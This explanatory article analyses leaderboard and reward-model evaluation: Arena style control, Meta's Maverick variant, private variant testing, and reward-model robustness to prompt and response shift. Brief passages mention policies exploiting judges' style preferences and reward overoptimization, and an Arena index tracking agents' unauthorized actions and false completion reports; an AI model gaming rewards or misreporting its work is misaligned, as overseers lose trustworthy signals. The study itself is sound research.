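In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked among the best models on the Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article, attributed this to its habit of writing lists with many line breaks, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing too many requests. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, responded in August with a correction much like AlpacaEval's. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style terms to the regression:

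$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a model's strength, and the four features $f_k$ are an answer's length in tokens and its counts of headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing each difference by the sum of the two values makes it relative to their size. Before normalization, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02.

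The length coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If each feature was normalized in the usual way, to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than the competing answer gained the equivalent of 43 rating points, enough to win 56% of the votes against an equally strong model.

These are some of the changes in rank, for all prompts and for the harder ones:

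| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval's baseline) | 16 → 11 | 11 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell furthest. Claude 3 Opus rose, as it had under AlpacaEval's length correction. It would have risen to 8th place with a control for formatting alone, but only to 14th with a control for length alone, so formatting can matter a lot for one model even though its average effect is small.

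LMSYS warned that its style-control analysis is observational, so the effect of better content can be wrongly attributed to length, as it can with AlpacaEval's correction. Controlling for lists and headers also doesn't remove any advantage GPT-4o-mini gained because its rivals refused to answer.

Arena still applies style control to its ratings in 2026, according to its site, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar correction for a rival leaderboard. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. The operators have also found biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 they began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in these battles the left-hand answer had an advantage, as did models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Since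 May 2026 the regression has included a term for each bias.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised Maverick, one of the two downloadable models, with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

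The downloadable Maverick was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when the Arena's operators added it a few days later (TechEDT, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta also told The Verge that it experiments with many versions. In Meta's defense, the article notes that the entry's name included the word "Experimental" and that no rule specifically forbade customized versions. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten their policy. They also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes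 the model's answers in these battles as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Thirty places is a large gap between two versions of one model, even though scores near the top can be close. Style is the obvious explanation given Meta's account of the tuning, but the versions may have differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of style alone. It is still good evidence that a developer can train a model toward human voters' preferences, much as a policy can learn an LLM judge's preferences.

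### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond Maverick. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their data cover 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on the Arena before Llama 4's release, or 43 including the separate image leaderboard, and that Google had tested 10. The companies could then publish only the score of the version they chose.

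Choosing the best-scoring variant inflates the score, as it does with training settings. If the measured scores of a company's variants have a standard deviation of $s$ points, the best of 10 will on average be $1.54s$ above the mean, the best of 20 $1.87s$, and the best of 50 $2.25s$. The dispute is about the size of $s$. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text, but about 100 points from 10 in a summary. These figures don't fit together well, since they imply an $s$ of 27 and 65 points respectively.

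In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation's variance was arbitrary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an $s$ of about 5. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so luck alone would produce a similar gain if all the variants were equally good.

But some variants win more votes than others. Singh and colleagues entered two different candidates for the final version of one Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of a little over two standard errors. They also entered two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap.

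LMArena also argues that fresh votes remove the selection bias, and that any gain left over comes from a better model. Fresh votes do correct for luck, but the remaining gain doesn't always mean the model is better, because voters can consistently favor a variant for its emoji. Whether helping companies find that variant is "a good thing", as LMArena puts it, depends on how far one trusts the voters' taste.

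The second complaint was about unequal access to data. A company can see the prompts from battles its model takes part in, so companies with the most popular models on the site see many. Singh and colleagues estimated that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, with Google and OpenAI at about a fifth each. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9%, not 8.8%. The two sides mostly agree, since the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper estimated that models that share only their weights received another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

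Some of the imbalance arose because LMArena chose to show some models more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Reweighting the votes can stop this from biasing the ratings, but the companies still keep the extra prompts.

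To see what such data are worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard:

| Share of training data from the Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge slipped slightly. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. The result is directly relevant to benchmarks scored by an LLM judge, though. Arena-Hard's prompts come from the Arena, so training on Arena data removes most of the difference between training and test prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. But the experiment varied the answers along with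 the prompts, so part of the gain may come from learning a style that the judge scored highly.

### The rules since then

The current policy, which Arena (2026) last updated on April 30, addresses the Maverick problem. A developer who wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, when the official list had only 47.

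Developers may still test several private variants and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues asked for every score to be permanent, but Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. The new votes remove the advantage of a lucky score in private testing, but developers can still choose the variant that voters like best.

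Arena has also added rankings that rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, tracks signals such as how often users correct a model during a task. In October it added an Alignment Index, which covers unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is complete.

The text ranking is still the best known, and its top scores are now very close. In the week of November 16, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and the model in 29th place had 1482, according to IT之家. At that gap, the leader would win only 56% of decisive votes between the two. Just 2 points separated 7th place from 10th.

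### What a high rank correlation misses

Suppose four companies each have an old and a new version of a model on the Arena, and a benchmark gives all eight a win rate. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Arena rating | Arena rank | Benchmark win rate | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new | 1400 | 1 | 51% | 2 |
| A, old | 1394 | 2 | 53% | 1 |
| B, new | 1300 | 3 | 36% | 4 |
| B, old | 1295 | 4 | 38% | 3 |
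| C, new | 1200 | 5 | 22% | 6 |
| C, old | 1193 | 6 | 24% | 5 |
| D, new | 1100 | 7 | 11% | 8 |
| D, old | 1096 | 8 | 12% | 7 |

The benchmark gets every comparison between companies right and every comparison between versions wrong. With $d_i$ as the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ as the number of models, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{8 \times 63} = 0.90$$

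Adding models makes the errors even harder to see. If all the models come in such pairs and the benchmark reverses every pair, the formula reduces to $1 - 6/(n^2-1)$. With 38 models, the number used to calculate AlpacaEval's 0.98, that gives 0.996. A benchmark could therefore be wrong about every new version and still have a higher correlation than AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's correlation can't rule out such errors, though this doesn't show that AlpacaEval makes them.

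The Arena can't settle many of these close cases either. In the same November week, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488 points and its newer K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1482, a gap that corresponds to K3 winning 50.9% of decisive votes between them. IT之家 had listed them at 1487 and 1485 a week earlier, so a 3-point drop had moved K3.1 Pro down five places. If a benchmark ranked K3.1 Pro above K3, nobody could tell from these ratings whether the benchmark or the Arena was wrong.

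A bias that a benchmark shares with the Arena can also raise the correlation between them. Dubois and colleagues calculated AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 months before the Arena introduced style control, so they validated a length-corrected benchmark against votes that still favored longer answers. A benchmark that ignored style completely might have matched those votes less well.

It would be more informative to have people compare the two versions directly on the same prompts, repeat this for many pairs of versions, and check how often the benchmark ranks the same one higher. This need not take many votes per pair when the difference is large enough to matter. If people prefer one version 55% of the time, about 400 votes, excluding ties, put its lead two standard errors above zero.

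## Reward models on unseen prompts and unseen response models

Win rates and Arena votes test finished policies. Researchers can test a reward model more directly by giving it answers whose ranking they already know and counting how often it ranks the better one first. They can also vary the prompts and the answers separately, whereas a win rate mixes the effect of new prompts with everything else that shaped the policy.

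### Four test sets from one dataset

Hong and colleagues built their test from UltraFeedback, in which each prompt comes with four answers from a pool of 17 models. They picked 51,200 prompts at random for training and held out the rest. For each training prompt, two of the four answers became the training pair. ArmoRM, the reward model that also labelled pairs for SimPO, served as the gold reward model and decided which answer was better. Four models from outside the pool (Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 2 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Mistral Instruct v0.2) then answered the same prompts, which gave four test sets:

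| Test set | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | Training prompts | The two pool answers left out of training |
| New prompts | Held-out prompts | Four pool answers |
| New response models | Training prompts | Four answers from the new models |
| Both new | Held-out prompts | Four answers from the new models |

With four answers per prompt, they measured agreement with the gold model by Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that counts pairs:

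$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the response models were also new. For comparison, four answers make six pairs, so a reward model that orders five pairs correctly and reverses one scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so these scores mean 85.3% and 79.4%, and the error rate rose by two-fifths. The first test set has only two answers per prompt, and Hong and colleagues report plain accuracy for it. Converting the other scores puts all four sets on the same scale (percent of pairs in the gold model's order):

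| Reward model built on | Both familiar | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.3 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

Reward models lost at most 0.8 points on unseen prompts, compared with 3.8 to 6.1 points on responses from unseen models. When both the prompts and the response models were unseen, they lost at most 0.5 points more than with unseen response models alone.

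The held-out prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so the experiment tests a real change in the answers but almost no change in the prompts. It therefore doesn't show that prompt shift is harmless.

Reward models may also lose accuracy on new response models partly because the answers are harder to rank. UltraFeedback's responses come from models ranging from GPT-4 down to Alpaca 7B and Pythia 12B, so in many pairs one answer is clearly better. The four new models are all small, instruction-trained and probably closer in quality, which would make their answers harder to rank even for a reward model trained on answers in their style. Difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two 3-billion-parameter reward models did equally well on familiar data but lost 3.8 and 5.4 points on the same new answers. Training a reward model on the new models' answers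 would show how much of the loss is due to difficulty. The study of fine-tuned judges on olympiad problems included a similar control, and retraining recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### Translated prompts and answers

An earlier experiment did change the source of the prompts, in a crude way. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took an OpenAssistant reward model and the human-rated Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The reward model knew such data in English. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the posts, the summaries, or both into French, German and Spanish, and averaged over the three languages:

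| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (answers) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. Results were nearly the same across the three languages, with accuracy on translated summaries of English posts between 65.2% and 66.4%.

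The last column measures whether the reward model knows when it is likely to be wrong. Its confidence in a verdict is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer it prefers. If it is well calibrated, it is right on about 80 of every 100 pairs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The *expected calibration error* sorts the pairs into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

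$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{confidence}(B_m) - \text{accuracy}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of pairs. If the reward model was overconfident in every bin, the error equals average confidence minus accuracy, and the table implies an average confidence of about 87% on English data, 86% with translated answers and 81% with translated prompts. On this reading, the reward model's confidence fell with translated prompts, where its accuracy hardly changed, but stayed about the same with translated answers, where its accuracy dropped. This is a problem for training a policy, because a reward model that scores the worse answer much higher pushes the policy hard toward that answer.

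Translation does not isolate the effect of response shift either. People rated the English summaries, and machine translation can blur the differences in wording that decided their ratings. Some of the 6.6 points may therefore reflect ratings that no longer match the translated summaries.

LeVine and colleagues also damaged the English text by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. When answers were lightly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they were heavily damaged, confidence fell sharply too, so calibration became excellent, but only because the reward model's low confidence now matched its near-chance accuracy. Translation had about the same effect as damaging 15% of the words.

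Even when the posts used as prompts had become random words, accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful to gibberish, so the reward model must have been judging the summaries largely on their own, perhaps by fluency or length. A reward model that ignored the prompt entirely would be robust to any prompt shift but useless whenever the right answer depends on the question.

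### Why changes in the answers cost more

The Bradley–Terry model also makes prompt effects hard to see. If an unfamiliar prompt raises the score of every answer to it by 3, no pair changes order and accuracy stays the same. But if an unfamiliar style raises the score of only one answer by 3, that answer can overtake a better one.

Much of reinforcement learning is also unaffected by adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt. Hong and colleagues train their policies with RLOO ("leave one out"), which subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so the added amount cancels. It does not cancel when comparing scores across prompts or combining several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that taking the lowest or the median of several reward models' scores is meaningless if each model adds its own prompt-dependent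 constant $C(x)$.

According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, and Qwen models longer answers. The survey also cites evidence that DPO's implicit rewards are worse than separate reward models at judging answers from a different policy, losing up to 7% in accuracy.

The bound from Tang and colleagues has one factor for the prompts and another for the policy, but it is little help in judging which shift matters more in practice. The single worst prompt sets the policy factor, which depends on the squared ratio between the new and old probabilities of a whole answer. If that squared ratio averages 1.05 for each token, the factor for a 200-token answer is $\sqrt{1.05^{200}}$, or about 131. By comparison, the error rate in the experiment by Hong and colleagues rose by a factor of 1.4.

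Response shift does not harm every kind of reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* calibrated its judge-based reward once, on answers from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and then froze it. The reward stayed well calibrated on 25,600 answers from a different model, Qwen3 1.7B, while training changed that model. Those questions had answer keys, and style doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, though it matters much more to the quality of a joke or a letter of complaint.

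### Growing hidden states

Hong and colleagues trace the weakness to the way the Bradley–Terry loss changes a reward model's internal representation. Just before the final layer, the model has condensed the prompt and answer into a vector $h$, its *hidden state*. The final layer is a single vector of weights, $W$, and the reward is their product:

$$r(x,y) = W^{\top} h(x,y) = \|W\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi$$

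The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector, and $\psi$ is the angle between the two.

The loss never reaches zero. When the preferred answer already leads by 5, the loss is 0.0067, and training can still lower it by widening the gap. Larger weights could widen it, but their norm began at about 1 and stayed between roughly 0.98 and 1.005, so the change has to come from the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of the two answers in a pair kept growing during training, much more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues argue, by analogy with a known problem in image classifiers, that the resulting spread in hidden-state norms makes the reward model overconfident on its training data and unreliable elsewhere.

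They support this by comparing norms across the test sets. The norms on unseen data differ from those on the training data after ordinary training, but match when their remedy is used. However, the norms they plot vary by only about 2% for the Llama 3B reward model and 7% for the Qwen 3B one. At a fixed angle, a 2% change in the norm changes the reward by 2%, which would reverse the ranking only of responses with nearly equal rewards. The spread in norms therefore looks more like a symptom of overfitting than the cause of the errors.

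Their tests of other loss functions also give mixed evidence for the theory. A loss that pushes the two scores further apart did worse than the ordinary one on every test set, as the theory predicts. A loss that stops widening the gap beyond a fixed size should have helped, but on new response models it slightly improved the two Llama reward models and made the two Qwen ones worse. Dividing the score gap by the size of the two scores, which removes any benefit from inflating them, gave the worst results of all. However, that loss can never assign a pair a probability above 80%, so its failure is only weak evidence against the theory.

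### A penalty that keeps rewards centred

The remedy is *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization*. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry loss for each batch $B$ of training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \lambda \left( \frac{1}{2|B|} \sum_{i=1}^{|B|} \big[\, r(x_i, y_{w,i}) + r(x_i, y_{l,i}) \,\big] \right)^{2}$$

The term in parentheses is the average reward in the batch, and $\lambda$, usually 0.001, sets how strongly training pulls that average toward zero.

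As written, the penalty does not limit extreme rewards, although Hong and colleagues say it does. Rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3 average zero, so they incur no penalty, and the same is true of 30, 10, −10 and −30. The gradient they derive, which pushes hardest on the answers with the largest rewards, belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared rewards. That penalty would be 5 for the first set and 500 for the second. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which penalty the training code uses, because only the squared version limits extreme rewards.

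Whatever the mechanism, the penalty improved agreement with the gold model. These are Kendall's $\tau$ values without and with it:

| Reward model built on | New prompts | Both new | Loss from new response models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.507 → 0.521 | 0.109 → 0.099 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.557 → 0.557 | 0.127 → 0.128 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.609 → 0.631 | 0.070 → 0.071 |
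| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.587 → 0.611 | 0.118 → 0.110 |

The last column, the difference between the first two, barely changes. The penalty made the larger reward models somewhat better at ranking answers in general, but they still lost nearly as much accuracy when the answers came from unfamiliar models. Even in the best case, the Qwen 3B model recovered only 1.2 of the about 6 percentage points of pairwise accuracy it had lost to response shift on the hardest test set.

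Other groups have had less success with similar penalties. *Helping or Herding?* had earlier used a version that squares the sum of the two rewards in each pair, to remove the arbitrary constant $C(x)$ before combining reward models. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists that version as an option in a widely used training library, off by default. In *BaseReward* (2025), which trained reward models for images and text together, accuracy declined as the weight on the pairwise penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, a hundred times the weight Hong and colleagues usually used.

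In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested the batch version of the penalty on a reward model built on Gemma 2B. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, was 72.23% with the penalty and 72.25% without. This suggests that the benefit is not general. It does not directly contradict the earlier findings, since RewardBench does not isolate new response models and Hong and colleagues saw larger gains in larger models.

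Xie and colleagues start from the same quantity, the distance between the two hidden states, but blame it for a different problem. The size of the training update for a pair is roughly

$$\text{update} \;\propto\; \underbrace{\big(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big)}_{\text{how wrong the ranking is}} \times \underbrace{\|h_w - h_l\|}_{\text{distance}}$$

When the model represents a correct program and one with a single bug almost identically, the distance between them is tiny, and training hardly corrects the model even if it ranks them the wrong way round. A refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request lie far apart, so that pair gets a large update even if the model already ranks it correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore weight each pair by the running average distance divided by that pair's distance. This raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points in four setups, and by 3 to 8 points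 on the reasoning pairs, where the distances are smallest. However, the method is fragile. Without the running average, accuracy in one setup fell to 67.8%, well below that of ordinary training.

### From the reward model to the policy

To test whether a better reward model trains a better policy, Hong and colleagues first trained a Qwen 2.5 1.5B policy against each of their two Qwen 3B reward models and scored its answers with the gold model, ArmoRM. Both policies improved for the first half of training. In the second half, the gold score stalled for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and kept rising for the policy whose reward model was trained with the penalty. The stall is a mild form of overoptimization, which the penalty seems to have postponed. Because ArmoRM also labelled the reward models' training data, the result shows how well the reward models copy ArmoRM, not how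 well they or ArmoRM serve people.

They then moved to larger reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 80,000 curated pairs from the company Skywork, and tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Qwen 2.5 1.5B policy | LC win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| Trained on the ordinary reward model | 8.41% | 2,180 |
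| Trained on the penalized reward model | 9.02% | 1,337 |

The abstract reports a 7% increase in win rate, but this is a relative figure. The win rates are 8.41% and 9.02%, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. Each has a standard error of about 1 point by the simple formula, so the difference is well within chance, and it would still be within chance if the length correction halved that error. Reinforcement learning with either reward model produced nearly all of the improvement over the starting policy.

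The drop in length, however, is 843 characters, or 39%, which is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. A fair summary is that the policy wrote much shorter answers and did about as well once the score was corrected for length. The score depends heavily on that correction because these answers are far shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and Hong and colleagues report no raw win rate.

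The penalized and ordinary reward models may differ in more than the penalty, because the researchers trained the first themselves but used Skywork's published model for the second. They also trained a version with a penalty so weak ($\lambda$ = 0.0001) that it should behave like an ordinary reward model. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, this version scored within about a point of Skywork's model in every category, so differences in the training recipe are probably small. They did not train a policy on it, which would have been the best check on whether the penalty caused the fall in length.

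### Hard and easy pairs

RM-Bench also offers a plausible reason for the shorter answers. It presents the same content in different styles. In its *easy* pairs the better answer also has the more attractive style, in *normal*, pairs the styles match, and in *hard* pairs the worse answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy changed with the strength of the penalty, in percent:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
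|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.9 points, lowered it on easy pairs by 6.5, and left overall accuracy unchanged. The penalty seems to have made the reward model rely less on style. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs, which measures that reliance, shrank from 40.6 points to 26.2. Hong and colleagues take the gain on hard pairs as a sign that the reward model captures subtle differences better. That improvement would be clearest on normal pairs, where style doesn't hint at the better response, but accuracy on them fell by 1.5 points.

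That may still be worthwhile, since a reward model that favors long, heavily formatted answers less strongly leaves the policy less to exploit. The policy experiment used a reward model with $\lambda$ = 0.001, which kept most of the accuracy on easy pairs, and the drop in length is what one would expect from it. But the reported gain of more than 5% on complex tasks comes from one column of this table, and the adjacent column shows a drop.

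### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

A penalty applied before reinforcement learning cannot account for how the policy will change. R2M, a method from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), instead updates the reward model throughout the run. When the policy writes an answer, R2M passes the policy's last-layer hidden states to the reward model along with the text. A small added module extracts useful information from these states and combines it with the reward model's representation of the answer. At first the combination consists almost entirely of that representation, but the policy's share grows during training.

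After each step, R2M retrains only the added module and the final scoring layer, which takes little compute. It needs no new preference labels because it treats the highest-reward answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-reward answer as rejected, then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to that pair. A second loss term spreads out the rewards within a group of answers, since these rewards otherwise move closer together as the policy's answers become more alike.

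Huang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback prompts and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0. For a Llama 3 8B policy trained with RLOO, the results were:

| Reward model | LC win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 1,899 |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 2,186 |
| Trained further on UltraFeedback beforehand | 30.5% | 2,172 |
| Scoring layer updated during the run | 31.0% | 2,150 |
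| R2M, with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | 2,276 |
| R2M | 34.5% | 2,011 |

R2M beat a frozen reward model by 6.1 points, which is about 2.6 standard errors by the simple formula. It also led by about 3 to 6 points with a smaller policy and with GRPO, a related training algorithm. The comparison with noise shows that the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states brought 2.6 of the 6.1 points, so the hidden states account for a little over half of the gain.

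It is less clear that R2M works by keeping up with the policy. The reward model supplies its own labels, so training would reinforce any mistaken preference for some style. Yet its accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs rose from 69.2% to 78.6% over the Llama run, passing the frozen reward model's 72.3%. Those pairs do not consist of the current policy's answers, so tracking the policy's drift can't explain why R2M overtook the frozen model. A simpler explanation is that the policy is a second capable model, and combining its representation of the text with the reward model's own improves accuracy. One test would be to feed in the starting policy's hidden states throughout the run. If that worked as well, real-time alignment would account for little of the improvement.

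## Training on one preference dataset and testing on others

In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, every prompt came from UltraFeedback and one gold model supplied every label. In practice, a reward model trained on one dataset has to score responses from different models to prompts from different sources, for people whose standards may differ from its labelers'.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested this with six public datasets. They compared explicit reward models, which have their own scoring layer, with DPO's implicit reward, which is computed from the ratio of a policy's probabilities to the reference model's. DPO's derivation suggests the two should be interchangeable.

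Each model was trained on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, or HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It was then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five others: the remaining two training datasets, Nectar (chat prompts), WebGPT (answers to questions from a Reddit forum) and summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and Nectar, and people labeled the rest. The three training datasets, three starting models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and three random seeds give 27 runs for each kind of reward. The paper reports 35 experiments in all, including two smaller controlled tests.

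These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the three models:

| Training set | Familiar data, explicit | Familiar data, implicit | Unfamiliar data, explicit | Unfamiliar data, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| Average | 76.6 | 76.7 | 66.3 | 63.5 |

The explicit and implicit reward models performed about equally well on familiar data, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. Its lead was more consistent on unfamiliar data, where it was ahead in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues reported that the implicit model trailed there by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

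Explicit reward models lost 10 points when tested on a new dataset and implicit ones lost 13, so the change of dataset mattered more than the kind of reward.

With Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 unfamiliar pairings, by 1.3 points at most. Its largest deficit with that model was 5 points, when it was trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar. Nectar takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF, so the change in the answers probably explains a good part of that deficit.

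### Changing only the prompts or only the answers

The controlled tests used Gemma 2B. To test prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same labelers had judged. To test response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and collected new answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and from a Llama 3 8B model that had undergone several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labeled the new answers using UltraFeedback's procedure.

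The explicit model was more accurate under both shifts. The response test isolates a single kind of shift better than the prompt test does, because summaries of news articles and Reddit posts differ in content and style as well as in their prompts.

### What the gap costs in iterative DPO

In *iterative DPO*, a reward's mistakes become training data. The policy writes eight answers to each new prompt, the reward picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. The updated policy then writes the next round of answers. Lin and colleagues ran this procedure twice from the same Gemma 2B policy, which had already had DPO training on UltraFeedback. One run used an explicit model to pick the pairs, and the other used the starting policy's implicit reward. The prompts came from a different collection, so both the prompts and the answers had shifted. These are the LC win rates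 on AlpacaEval:

| Reward that picked the pairs | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit model raised the starting policy's win rate by 3.8 points, while the implicit reward raised it by only 1.0. The final gap of 2.7 points is roughly two standard errors by the simple formula, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

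Lower accuracy may not fully explain the gap. In the first round, the implicit reward scores answers from the same policy that defines it. It gives the highest scores to answers that DPO had already made more probable, so the new pairs mostly push the policy further in the same direction. A separately trained model can rank the answers differently. Repeating the experiment with the implicit reward of another, equally accurate DPO policy would separate this effect from that of lower accuracy.

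### Why the implicit reward transfers worse

Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward depends on how well the model generates text, so weaknesses in generation also affect its scores. They also cite a conjecture that writing a good answer is harder than recognizing one. From this, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO learns the harder task and needs a larger model to fit it.

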